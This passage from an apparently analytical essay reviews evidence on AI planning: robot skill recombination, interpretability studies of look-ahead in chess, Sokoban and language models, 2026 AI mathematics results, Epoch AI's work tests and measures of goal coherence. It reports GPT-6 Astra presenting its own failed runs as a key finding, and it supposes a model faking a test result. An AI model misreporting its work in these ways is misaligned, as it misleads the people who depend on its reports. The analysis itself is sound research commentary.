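The hand-over between the two skills is a likely reason. In the demonstrations, the robot always had the green cube in its gripper when it moved to the green plate. If it has just picked up the yellow cube, the scene is new even though both skills are familiar. The robot has to carry physical details, such as the angle at which it is holding the cube, from one skill into the next, whereas a sub-call in the RLM can return a one-word label and discard everything else.

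A robot trained with CRAFT coped better when the researchers changed its instruction partway through a task. It was reaching for the red cube when the instruction changed, and it turned towards the blue one. It later switched plates in response to another change. It could begin a skill from a position it had reached while carrying out another.

Other groups worked on the same problem in 2026. According to Yang and colleagues, Xie and colleagues found that such models can struggle with new combinations of learned skills, Zhai and colleagues trained skills that a robot can reuse in new combinations, and Peng and colleagues generated attempts at new combinations and kept the successful ones as training examples.

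### New tasks with coaching

Broader training seems to help a good deal. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Physical Intelligence model with about 5 billion weights, trained on data from many robots, videos of people and material from the web. The data include failures and clumsy attempts, with labels for speed, quality and mistakes, so that users can ask for a fast attempt without mistakes. The model was still the newest research model on Physical Intelligence's website in October 2026.

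The model can receive the overall task, the next step in words and a picture of how the scene should look shortly afterwards. A separate image generator makes the picture and replaces it when the step changes or after four seconds. The picture can show details that are hard to put into words, such as how the gripper should hold a fridge handle. Ai and colleagues call the generator a world model, but its pictures show a desired result. The system doesn't use the generator to compare the results of several possible actions, so this isn't consequentialist reasoning as defined here.

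π0.7 could do some short new tasks straight away, such as scooping rice into a cooker or wiping a pair of headphones. It could also follow instructions that went against its training data, such as putting rubbish in the bin for dishes and dishes in the rubbish. When asked to move food from the microwave to the fridge, the reverse of the demonstrated task, it needed the generated pictures to succeed. Ai and colleagues put success at 60 to 80 per cent on new tasks or new pairings of task and robot, and often above 90 per cent on familiar ones.

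In one test, a model had to fold a shirt with a large two-armed industrial robot, although all its shirt-folding data came from other robots, mostly much smaller ones. It succeeded 80 per cent of the time, compared with 80.6 per cent for ten experienced human operators who were also folding shirts with that robot for the first time. The model adapted the skill to the larger arms by gripping the cloth from directly above, whereas operators of the small robot had tilted the gripper.

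The robot needed help with longer tasks. The company's own account, Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), reports that the robot made a few false starts and did part of the job when asked to load a sweet potato into an air fryer. It did much better when a person told it each step, such as "open the air fryer". The researchers then trained another model on those instructions so that it could give the steps, and the robot did about as well without the person. As with RLM-27B, the system could carry out the steps before it could find the right sequence, and it learned the sequence from worked examples.

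It is hard to say how new these tasks were. After a long search, Physical Intelligence found two episodes in its own data in which a robot closed an air fryer, and some related material in a public dataset. Ai and colleagues accept that the model may mostly be "remixing" behaviour from other situations, and say this is the essence of compositional generalization. They also found that removing the most varied fifth of the robot data hurt performance on new tasks much more than removing a random fifth. This fits earlier evidence that networks must be trained on a skill in many combinations before they can use it in a new one.

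## What researchers find inside networks that seem to plan

A robot loading an air fryer could look the same from outside whether it was following habits or predicting outcomes. But researchers can record every number an artificial network computes and change any of them.

### Reading a network and changing it

A network computes in layers, each of which passes its results to the next. These results, called activations, are numbers that depend on the input. To probe a network, researchers record its activations for many inputs and train a small separate program, the probe, to predict something from those activations, such as the move a chess network will play on its next turn. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about that move.

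In an intervention, researchers change some activations partway through the computation and see what happens to the output. They can set the activations to zero (ablation), replace them with activations from a different input (activation patching) or push them in a chosen direction (steering).

A feature circuit gives a more detailed picture. To build one, researchers train an extra model to rewrite the network's activations as a list of features. Each feature ideally responds to a single concept, and most are zero for any given input. The researchers then trace how strongly each feature raises or lowers the others, through to the output. People label the features by reading the texts that activate them most, so the result depends partly on their judgement.

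Decoding a future word from a model's activations doesn't prove that the model planned it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, imagine a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe trained on its activations could predict numbers several places ahead, but the model only has to add two each time. A probe can also pick up information that the network never uses. Similarly, the theorem that general agents contain a world model doesn't show that they use that model.

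*Parascopes* (Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues, 2025) uses a weaker standard for planning. It counts a model as planning its next paragraph if information about the paragraph can be decoded before the model writes it. The researchers took a small Llama model's activations at a paragraph break and tried to reconstruct what came next. Their two methods scored 0.43 and 0.55 for similarity, compared with 0.20 for text written without context and 0.82 for a fresh attempt by the model. Showing the model the first five tokens of the real paragraph gave 0.50. But the subject of a paragraph often follows from the user's question, so a model could have this information without having planned anything. Pochinkov and colleagues also warn that a complex probe may infer plans that aren't there.

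### Strong chess without a visible search

The largest network in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* reached grandmaster level at chess against humans without explicit search. It also solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 chess puzzles. Only 1.33 per cent of the puzzle positions were in its training data, so it can't have memorized most of the answers. It might have used heuristics that work in many positions, or looked ahead internally.

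Smaller networks from the same study all had the same number of weights but different numbers of layers. Those with two layers solved 55 per cent of puzzles, those with four solved 41 per cent, and those with 8, 16 or 32 solved about 80 per cent. More layers could help a network look further ahead, but they could also help it apply more heuristics one after another.

The large network also had an odd weakness in winning positions. In one game, a smaller version could have forced checkmate in three moves but chose a move that led to mate in five, because both moves fell into its highest value category. It had no record of its earlier moves, so it could drift from one winning plan to another and even end up with a draw. The researchers therefore had Stockfish choose among the top five moves when all five seemed almost certain to win.

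Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, tested a similar network on unusual kinds of position that they had removed from its training data, such as those in which a player has three queens. They had trained the network to copy Stockfish's best move. In puzzles with such positions, 99.6 per cent of its moves were legal, and it fully solved 54.7 per cent of the puzzles, compared with 58.8 per cent of ordinary ones. Its few illegal moves in these puzzles all involved a pinned piece, which may not move because it shields the king. The legality of such a move depends on the relative positions of several pieces.

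In more extreme positions, the network was much better at following the rules than at choosing strong moves. On boards with up to 15 white knights, 90.2 per cent of its moves were legal, but only 2 per cent matched Stockfish's first choice. In tournaments against five weakened engines, it came third in standard chess and fifth in Chess960, which shuffles the pieces behind the pawns at the start. It came last in Horde, where White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all the pawns. It still won 76 of its 250 games as Black, although its training had never included that goal.

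The network's ratings against people and bots on Lichess were almost the same in standard chess (1550) and Chess960 (1571). Mészáros and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar starting positions also hurt human players, who rely on memorized openings, whereas an engine searches for the best move as usual. The network's losses to the engines are consistent with heuristics tuned to ordinary games, but look-ahead learned from those games might fail in the same places, so we can't tell from these results which the network was using.

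### Arithmetic by many small rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found a clearer case of heuristics when they studied how four language models answer short problems such as 226 − 68. They found no sign that the models used a procedure like the one children learn at school. One neuron, a single unit of the network, responded to subtractions whose answers lie between 150 and 180, and made every number in that range more likely. Others responded to different patterns, such as an even first number. Each of these neurons added a little to the score of the right answer, 158, and together they made it the most likely.

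For each operation, Nikankin and colleagues picked out the 200 most important neurons in each of 16 layers of Llama3-8B and matched 91 per cent of them to a simple rule. When they switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy fell by an average of 29 points, from about 95 per cent, on problems to which the rule applied, and by much less on other problems. In another model, Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 neurons per layer that matched the problem brought accuracy close to zero.

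The models' mistakes also fit this account. Problems they got wrong had, on average, more matching neurons than problems they got right, but those neurons supported the correct answer slightly less, a kind of failure that a proper subtraction procedure would not produce.

This is an unusual kind of recombination, in which many heuristics act on the same answer at once instead of one after another. The four models date from 2021 to 2024 and had to answer without writing out any working. They also read each number up to about 1,000 as a single symbol, which makes it hard to work digit by digit. The result is therefore a poor guide to what a current model does when it writes out its steps. Nikankin and colleagues note that other researchers found real algorithms in small networks trained only on one type of arithmetic.

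### Look-ahead inside a chess network

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked inside a network from the Leela project. They used 22,500 puzzles that it solved but a smaller version did not. In one puzzle, White gives up a knight, Black's pawn takes it, and White's rook delivers checkmate on the third move, counting each player's turn as a move.

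The network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so Jenner and colleagues could test where it held information about that third move. They made a small change to each position, such as removing a piece, that altered the network's choice but hardly affected the weaker version. They then copied the activations for one square from the changed position into the computation for the original one. In the tenth layer, copying the activations for the third move's destination square would have cut the probability of the correct first move from 50 to 13 per cent on average. Excluding the changed square and the first move's destination, the next most influential square would have cut it only to about 37 per cent.

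They also found an attention head, a component of the network, that often carried information from the third move's square back to the first move's. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting a single number in this head to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network, was enough to cut a probability of 50 per cent to 18 per cent or less. A probe predicted the third move's destination with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

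The interventions show that the network uses information about a future move to choose the present one, but Jenner and colleagues did not test whether it compares several possible futures. Cruz (2025) came closer to testing this in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, using 609 puzzles with two roughly equal lines of play. Disturbing the network's information about the third move in one line often made it more likely to choose the first move of the other. We would expect this if the network were comparing the two lines.

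Cruz also found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, though the evidence for the seventh was weak. The look-ahead didn't seem to be a single process, since the attention head that Jenner and colleagues had identified mattered most when checkmate was near, and another head mattered more when it was not. Cruz could not rule out sophisticated pattern matching, such as a large set of learned links between later squares and earlier moves. Even so, the results make it less safe to assume that a chess network that plays without outside search never predicts outcomes.

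Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that the same network sometimes looks ahead correctly and then plays a wrong move. They worked out which move it would choose if the computation stopped after each layer. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, an earlier layer favoured the right move but the final output did not. The network still showed signs of look-ahead in these puzzles, since cutting the link between the third and first moves made the right move less likely, much as it did in the puzzles the network solved.

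The last layers seemed to favour safe moves. Among a general set of puzzles, 57 per cent of those where the network lost the right answer required a sacrifice, compared with 26 per cent of those it solved. Sandmann and colleagues then steered a late layer to give less weight to the opponent's threats. This recovered the right move in 71.7 per cent of the 8,648 puzzles. With the same change, the network solved 519 more of the 10,000 general puzzles but failed 129 that it had solved before.

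They also checked whether the training targets would have favoured safe moves in these positions, and found that they would not. The search that supplies those targets would have given the right move 93.1 per cent of the weight, on average. A preference for safety probably serves the network well in ordinary games and carries over to positions where it doesn't. Look-ahead therefore competes with learned habits to influence the network's choice, much as shard theory would lead us to expect. Evidence that a network looks ahead doesn't show that look-ahead controls what it does.

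### Plans for pushing boxes

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes through a maze onto marked squares. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle impossible. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque et al., 2024) studies a small network with 1.29 million weights that learned the game by reinforcement learning. The network has no built-in planner or model of the game, but it runs through its layers several times before each move, so it can revise its internal state.

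Researchers could use probes to read a plan from the agent's internal state, and changing that state changed what the agent did. The plan got closer to the agent's eventual route with each pass through the layers, and Taufeeque and colleagues compare the process to a heuristic search. The agent sometimes put off a push it couldn't undo. When it moved in circles, its plan changed 60 per cent faster than at other times, which suggests it was using the delay to improve the plan.

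Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) reached similar conclusions in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They edited the stored plan in levels where the agent or a box could take a shortcut. In versions of the agent with different numbers of layers and passes, editing the agent's route worked very well. Editing the box's route was less reliable, but still worked significantly more often than pushing the activations in random directions. Even an agent with a single layer refined its plan over repeated passes. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) examines the network's individual filters to work out how it builds the plan.

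The evidence of planning is stronger here than in chess, because researchers can watch the plan improve before the agent acts on it. It also shows that reinforcement learning can produce planning that nobody designed, as people who expect consequentialist reasoning in advanced AI would predict. But the agent has only ever had to make plans about boxes and walls.

### Words that models prepare for

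Language models write one token at a time, so planning would mean choosing a later word and then writing the words that lead to it. Hanna and Ameisen require both forward and backward planning. In forward planning, an internal representation of a word causes the model to write that word later. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write words that prepare for that word.

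Suppose a model reads "The capital of Texas" and already has a representation of Austin. If removing that representation stops the model from writing "Austin" later, the model is planning forward. It is probably not planning backward, because the next word, "is", would be the same whatever the capital was.

A simple test of backward planning uses "a" and "an". To continue "Someone who handles financial records is", the model has to choose the article before it writes "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen gave such sentences to Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. All of them did well when the answer was "a", which is more common, and the smallest wrote "a" every time. When the answer was "an", only the model with 14 billion weights was right more than 80 per cent of the time. In a related task, some smaller models worked out the right number but still chose the wrong verb to go before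 it, writing phrases like "there are 1 dog".

In the feature circuits, a feature for accounting activated others that made "an" more likely. Hanna and Ameisen confirmed this by changing the strength of such features. Setting them to zero in sentences the models had got right made "an" less likely. Multiplying them by five in sentences the models had got wrong made "an" much more likely, even in models with 4 and 8 billion weights. Neither change had much effect where the answer was "a".

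Hanna and Ameisen argue that the model is not just treating "an accountant" as a single phrase. Models also choose correctly between "is" and "are" before a number, as in "there is 1 dog left", which is much less likely to be stored as one unit. They also repeated the intervention while holding all the other features fixed, and most of the effect disappeared. The planned word was therefore acting through other features that choose the article, as one would expect of a plan.

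Rhymes require planning over a longer distance. As Hanna and Ameisen describe it, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a line about someone who saw a carrot and had to grab it. The model continued with a line about hunger that ended in "rabbit". Changing a feature for "rabbit" changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it, which meets both conditions for planning.

The Qwen-3 models mostly used a simpler mechanism. In the largest one tested, which completed about 60 per cent of couplets with a correct rhyme, features marking the approaching end of the second line triggered retrieval of the rhyme sound from the first. When Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for the original rhyme and strengthened those for another, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, which is forward planning.

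To look for backward planning, the researchers tested whether the earlier words in the second line led up to the new rhyme. They removed the last word and asked the steered model to supply it, once after a line written with the new rhyme in view and once after the original line. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often in both cases, so the earlier words in the new line had not made that rhyme more likely. In a few exceptions, a feature for "night" became active early enough to produce the whole phrase "in the night".

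### Where the rhyme is stored

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) asked where in the text a model holds information about the coming rhyme. They tested 14 models from three families, with up to 70 billion weights. In the largest model of each family, a probe could predict the rhyme better from activations at the line break than from those at the first word of the second line. Probe results alone might suggest that all three models planned the rhyme before starting the second line.

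Activation patching gave a different result. Ma and Rui took two first lines that differed only in their last word, such as "doom" and "dread", and copied activations from one into the other. If the copied activations controlled the rhyme, the second line would rhyme with the wrong word. In one successful case, the line after "doom" ended with "a creaking bed". These are the shares of second lines that took the wrong rhyme when Ma and Rui replaced the activations in every layer:

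| Model | Replaced at the last word | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

The Qwen and Llama models had information about the rhyme at the line break but hardly used it, relying instead on the last word of the first line. Only Gemma-3-27B shifted control of the rhyme to the line break, mainly through five attention heads. Size doesn't explain the difference, since the Llama model is more than twice as large as Gemma. The percentages are rough because the test used only five pairs of lines, but the gap between Gemma and the others is too large for this to matter much.

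Even the Gemma result meets only the first of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions, because Ma and Rui measured whether the second line ended with the new rhyme but not whether the words before it led up to it.

### One planner or several

If planning relies on one general faculty, as Yudkowsky expects, the same parts of a network should do the planning in very different tasks. Researchers can test this in language models, but not in the chess and Sokoban networks, which have each learned only one game. So far, the evidence from language models points to separate mechanisms. Hanna and Ameisen found a common pattern in the successful cases, in which a feature for the planned word activates features that prepare for it, but the circuits differed from task to task. A model could plan for "accountant" and still not plan for a rhyme. They call this "piecemeal" planning, and suggest that a model learns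 each kind when it becomes useful enough for predicting text.

Larger models or different training might change this. When a model learns to predict existing text, it sees the correct "an" even if it would have written "a", so it never has to continue from its own bad choice. In reinforcement learning, a model has to continue from whatever it wrote. Hanna and Ameisen therefore expect such training to put more pressure on models to plan. The strongest models of 2026 have had a great deal of reinforcement learning and are far more capable than the models in these studies.

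A direct test would be to find the activations that represent a plan in one domain, such as mathematics, and disable them while the model plans something unrelated, such as a journey. If both kinds of planning failed and the model's other abilities were unaffected, the two would probably share a planner. None of these studies included such a test, and none found a planner that works across domains.

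## What AI results in mathematics and professional work show

We have to judge the strongest models of 2026 mainly by what they produce. Mathematical proofs are especially useful for this because experts can read them line by line and work out where each idea came from.

### Points one unit apart

In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart in a row give n − 1 pairs. A square grid with spacing 1/5 gives more, because a point well inside it is one unit from twelve others. Four of these are five steps away along a row or column, and the other eight are three steps away in one direction and four in the other, since 3² + 4² = 5². Finer grids can give each point more such neighbours, but the number grows very slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, so that for any fixed exponent above 1,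 such as 1.01, the number of pairs is less than n raised to that exponent once n is large enough.

An internal OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified version of the model's proof. Each grid point, a steps across and b steps up, can be treated as the number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. The twelve neighbours then correspond to numbers of size 1, such as 3/5 + 4i/5. The proof replaces these numbers with larger systems called number fields. The degree of a number field is how many ordinary fractions it takes to specify one of its numbers, which is two for a + bi.

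The model built its point sets from number fields of degree 2f, with f growing without limit. The numbers of points and pairs both grow exponentially with f. If there were 1,000^f points and 1,100^f pairs, for example, n points would form about n^1.014 pairs for every f, and the conjecture would be false. The exponent in Alon and colleagues' worked example exceeds 1 by only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but any fixed excess is enough to disprove the conjecture.

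For this to work, a certain measure of the number fields' complexity must stay bounded as the degree grows. Golod and Shafarevich had already shown how to build infinite towers of such fields, and other mathematicians had used the towers to design error-correcting codes and pack spheres. Each field must also contain many numbers of size 1. To find them, the proof sorts many products of primes into fewer classes, so some products must share a class. Dividing one of these by another in the same class leads to a number of the right kind. Ellenberg and Venkatesh had used a similar argument for another purpose, but they needed only one such number.

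Alon and colleagues identify letting the degree of the number fields grow without limit as a new ingredient. Mathematicians had thought of using number fields to look for counterexamples, but most experts probably believed the conjecture, so they had little reason to persist. The model's recorded reasoning includes the idea that an enormous degree might be "a source of possible counterexamples". Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* quotes Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, as saying the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming".

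A computer-checked version of the proof in *Beyond the Library* (2026) supports this description. It assumes only two earlier results, both from the theory behind the towers, and derives the rest in 14,831 lines of Lean, a language for writing such proofs.

The disproof is therefore a good example of recombination, and a much harder one than the string puzzles in the training experiments. Number fields don't appear in the question, which is about points in a plane, so the model had to find the parts as well as combine them. The mathematician Will Sawin noticed that the proof was more complicated than necessary, since it used several primes where one would do.

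Human mathematicians also recombine known methods. Venkatesh had used an infinite sequence of number fields to pack spheres. So calling the disproof a recombination doesn't make it shallower than human work. But the problem may have been especially suited to recombination. Several experts told Scientific American that a proof that Erdős was right would have been much richer, because such proofs usually require completely new insights.

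It is less clear how much search the model did. Alon and colleagues report that it generated the mathematics "in one shot" and that people then used another OpenAI model to improve the presentation. But the newsletter Natural20 points out that OpenAI did not disclose the number of attempts or the computing cost, and that outside experts saw only an edited version of the model's reasoning. The successful attempt would count as one shot even if 999 earlier attempts had failed. Outsiders also do not know whether the training data included a discussion linking the two subjects.

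### A counterexample that looked like a miracle

A polynomial map uses polynomial formulas to turn a list of numbers into another list, here of the same length. The Jacobian conjecture was that if such a map never sends two nearby points to the same place, then it never sends two distant points to the same place either, and another polynomial map can reverse it. In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in three dimensions. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked it by computer in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. They note that Alpöge credited another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, with prompting the question and Anthropic's Claude Fable with work leading to the map.

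The map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, which anyone can check by substitution. It was much harder to see why such a map should exist. Terence Tao observes in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that more than a thousand coefficients have to cancel for the map to qualify as a counterexample, far more than the number of coefficients that can be varied freely. He concludes that brute force would have been very unlikely to find it.

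Tao then explains the example using little more than the multiplication of polynomials. We can write the cubic (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) as a quadratic times x − 1, x − 2 or x − 3. Multiplication therefore sends three distant pairs, each with a linear and a quadratic factor, to the same cubic. But once the scale of the factors is fixed, it never sends two nearby pairs to the same cubic, because the root of the linear factor stays well away from the roots of the quadratic.

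This is almost a counterexample, but the pairs don't form an ordinary three-dimensional space. The pairs with a fixed scale form a curved four-dimensional space, and Tao takes a three-dimensional slice of it. One of the three essentially different kinds of slice is ordinary space in different coordinates, and a polynomial change of variables turns it into the original example. Tao calls this a miracle and has no fully satisfactory geometric explanation for it.

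In this account, the ingredients are old and even elementary, and only the discovery that one slice has the right shape is new. But Tao was working backwards from a known answer, and Claude may have reached it in some other way. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, in *Jacobian Conjecture*, instead use some simple properties to explain which terms appear in the formula, but not their coefficients. People can often find a route from familiar ideas to a result they already know, so a short route found afterwards doesn't show that the result was easy to reach. Tao's calculation makes blind search an unlikely explanation, but Claude may still have tried many possibilities guided by some idea of what to look for.

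### Hundreds of results, and the problems behind them

Looking only at famous successes also leaves out the problems on which a model failed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) counts 706 significant results that OpenAI released at once in October 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) reports that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (October 2026), the model solved or made progress on 372 of them, or about 9 per cent. That rate is extraordinary for open problems, but someone who read only the manuscripts would learn nothing about the more than 3,600 problems on which the model made no progress.

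A reasoning model given a single prompt can propose and reject many approaches before it writes its answer, so most of the search may take place in text that nobody outside the company reads.

The search is easier to see in AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model proposes programs, an evaluator scores them and the system builds on the best. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), the mathematician Javier Gómez-Serrano describes trying it on 67 problems with colleagues. It slightly improved on the best known solution for 23, matched it for 36 and fell short on the rest. Gómez-Serrano said an expert in the relevant area might have obtained any one of the results in a few months. The system could try many options because the evaluator scored each one.

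### A proof that nobody yet understands

The Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, states that all the zeros of the zeta function, except some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. These zeros help mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. In August 2026, a research version of Claude proved that at least 67.2 per cent of the zeros covered by the hypothesis lie on the line, up from 41.6 per cent. *Anthropic Searched the Riemann Hypothesis Using 31M Output Tokens* (2026) reports that this took about as much text as a couple of hundred novels.

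To introduce the result, Anthropic described two lines of earlier human work. One had gradually raised the proven percentage, and the other had extended techniques that Montgomery introduced in 1973 to study how the zeros are distributed along the line. This suggests that the August result also drew on known methods. Anthropic acknowledged that its technique couldn't lead to a proof of the full hypothesis.

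Alpöge announced such a proof on 20 November, which he found with Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, more than a thousand times as many as the unit distance proof in *Beyond the Library*. Williams reports that independent mathematicians ran it through several proof-checking programs, which confirmed every step. Nobody has yet extracted the main ideas. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version exceeded 250,000 pages and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

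In March, Tao had said that mathematicians valued such problems partly because they expected a solution to need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. A new connection would recombine existing skills, while a new type of mathematics might require skills nobody yet had. The Riemann proof could contain either or both.

The proof's length can't show whether it contains something new. At the lowest level, every Lean proof combines a few basic logical steps, so in that sense all of mathematics is recombination. A better sign of something new would be a definition or general theorem that much of the proof relies on and that mathematicians then find useful elsewhere. Alessandro Maria Masullo's 900-page draft, written without AI assistance, may eventually provide a human proof for comparison, but mathematicians are still checking it.

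### Long proofs and Yudkowsky's concession

The disproof of the unit distance conjecture fits quite well with Yudkowsky's concession that a wide memory and deep search might be enough to prove a famous conjecture. The model found relevant techniques in distant fields and kept working on a difficult construction. Jacob Tsimerman, one of the nine mathematicians who examined the proof, said AI systems can work for longer and "in more treacherous waters than mathematicians".

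The systems behind the 2026 results are less specialized than the prover he imagined. They are language models that can also write software and answer questions about almost anything. This supports his view that abilities come in bundles, but only weakly, because developers train these models on many kinds of task, so their skill in several fields may come from practice in each.

Benchmark results fit either view. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports scores on an index compiled by the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics. It was also strong in software engineering, but its score of 164 was behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

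Williams reports that Yudkowsky reacted to the Riemann proof with alarm, calling the hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI" and saying that people had identified it as one in advance. This is hard to reconcile with his concession, which implies that a great proof alone is weak evidence of a dangerous kind of reasoning. He could reply that he was never confident the shallow method would work, or that a general-purpose model with this ability is more worrying than a specialized prover. The second reply makes the model's generality the cause for concern, rather than the theorem.

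A long proof requires persistence. The prover has to choose useful intermediate theorems, abandon approaches that fail and return to the original target. Soares would expect a system that finished such a project to show something like wanting, in his behavioural sense. But Alpöge worked with Claude on the Riemann proof, and some of the persistence may have come from him or from a surrounding program.

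Even if it all came from Claude, the goal could have been entirely mathematical, as it is for a Countdown player comparing expressions. Reaching such a goal is good evidence that a model can search for a distant target, but little evidence about whether it would choose actions in the world based on their results.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom imagined a system that did care about the world in this way. Asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis, it turned the solar system into computing hardware. Claude's proof shows that a system can do the mathematics without such measures. This doesn't refute Bostrom, whose scenario was about what a far more powerful system might do if nothing limited its pursuit of the goal.

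### Work without a proof checker

Professional work usually has no equivalent of Lean. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI tested six models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Epoch checked the results against the requirements it would set for an employee, so a score of 100 per cent would mean that it could hand the task over. In October, the highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average.

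The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on those that required judgement. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart even when given many examples of Epoch's graphic style. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

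*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported the next round in November, which included newer models. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, though the two are about equal on Epoch's index of benchmark results. None of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

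These averages could understate progress, because Epoch drops tasks that models have mastered. By October it had removed a simple chart-making task, which Fable 5.1 could usually do acceptably in one try.

Reusing existing ideas was a weakness in these research tasks, but it helped to disprove the unit distance conjecture. This may be because proofs are easier to check than research plans. Working out a proof eventually shows whether an old technique works on a new problem, but a research plan that reuses an old idea can look reasonable while missing the point. A model that prefers its own weaker output gains little from a second attempt, because it can't reliably tell which attempt is better. The models may have had most of the skills they needed but lacked a way to recognize a good combination.

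An experienced researcher might avoid the mistake with the token limit by habitually checking for cut-off answers before interpreting the results. A model could learn this habit too, and could then get this part of the work right without comparing any outcomes. The mistake is therefore not necessarily a failure of consequentialist reasoning, although a researcher who predicted the effect of a low limit would also have avoided it by raising the limit.

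## Whether capable models act on one set of goals

A model could compare outcomes before every action and still pursue a different goal in each task. Suppose a restaurant owner suspects that a cook cares only about saving money. The owner could ask the cook to choose between pairs of ingredients and see whether the cook always picks the cheaper one. The owner could also check whether the cook's mistakes lean in one direction, with portions often too small but never too large. Or the owner could see whether a trick the cook uses at the restaurant, such as buying fish on its last day of sale, is one the cook also uses when catering a wedding.

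To judge whether an AI model acts on one set of goals, researchers look for preferences that stay stable across contexts, errors that lean one way, and strategies that carry over from one task to another. None of these is conclusive, because unrelated causes can produce behavior that looks like the pursuit of one goal. For example, a cook who seems intent on saving money may choose cheap ingredients because the owner praises thrift, serve small portions because the scales are faulty, and buy old fish out of habit. The harness, meaning the software that runs the model, can also supply the goal, so researchers have to check that the goal persists when the harness changes.

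### Consistent answers

Someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. If all of a model's choices fit together in this way, we can give each outcome a number, its utility, so that the model always chooses the outcome with the higher number. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues tested whether a utility function could describe language models' choices across many scenarios. They found that the more capable the model, the better its stated preferences fitted together. They take this as a sign that models form value systems as they improve, and they warn that adjusting a model's outward behaviour may not be enough to steer it.

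We should expect some of this increase whatever the choices are based on. When a model compares three outcomes in pairs and answers at random, there are eight equally likely sets of answers. Two of them are circular, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, so the model contradicts itself a quarter of the time. A model that understands the questions better will answer less randomly and contradict itself less. Even a model that always picked the alphabetically first option would never contradict itself, and a utility function would describe its answers perfectly.

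The models' answers presumably make more sense than that, but they may still come from knowledge rather than goals. Training text contains many human judgements about which outcomes are better, and a capable model could reproduce a typical ranking of outcomes just as it reproduces the order of the planets.

Stated preferences also may not match behavior. A model might rank honesty above success in a questionnaire and then fake a test result in a coding job. A stronger test would be to estimate a model's utilities from its answers and use them to predict what it does in unrelated jobs where nobody asks what it prefers. If the predictions were accurate, and people could not easily change the ranking with a new prompt, there would be much stronger evidence that the model acts on one set of goals.

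### Errors that lean one way

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied what models do when they fail. They split a model's error on a task into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the right one. Variance is how much the results of repeated attempts scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its mistakes have no common direction.

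One of the tasks was SWE-bench, in which a model repairs real software and small programs called unit tests check the repair. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, a model that passes a certain unit test in 80 per cent of attempts has an average result of 0.8. Its bias² is then 0.2² = 0.04 and its variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so variance makes up four fifths of the total error of 0.20. If the model never passes, the error is 1 and all of it is bias.

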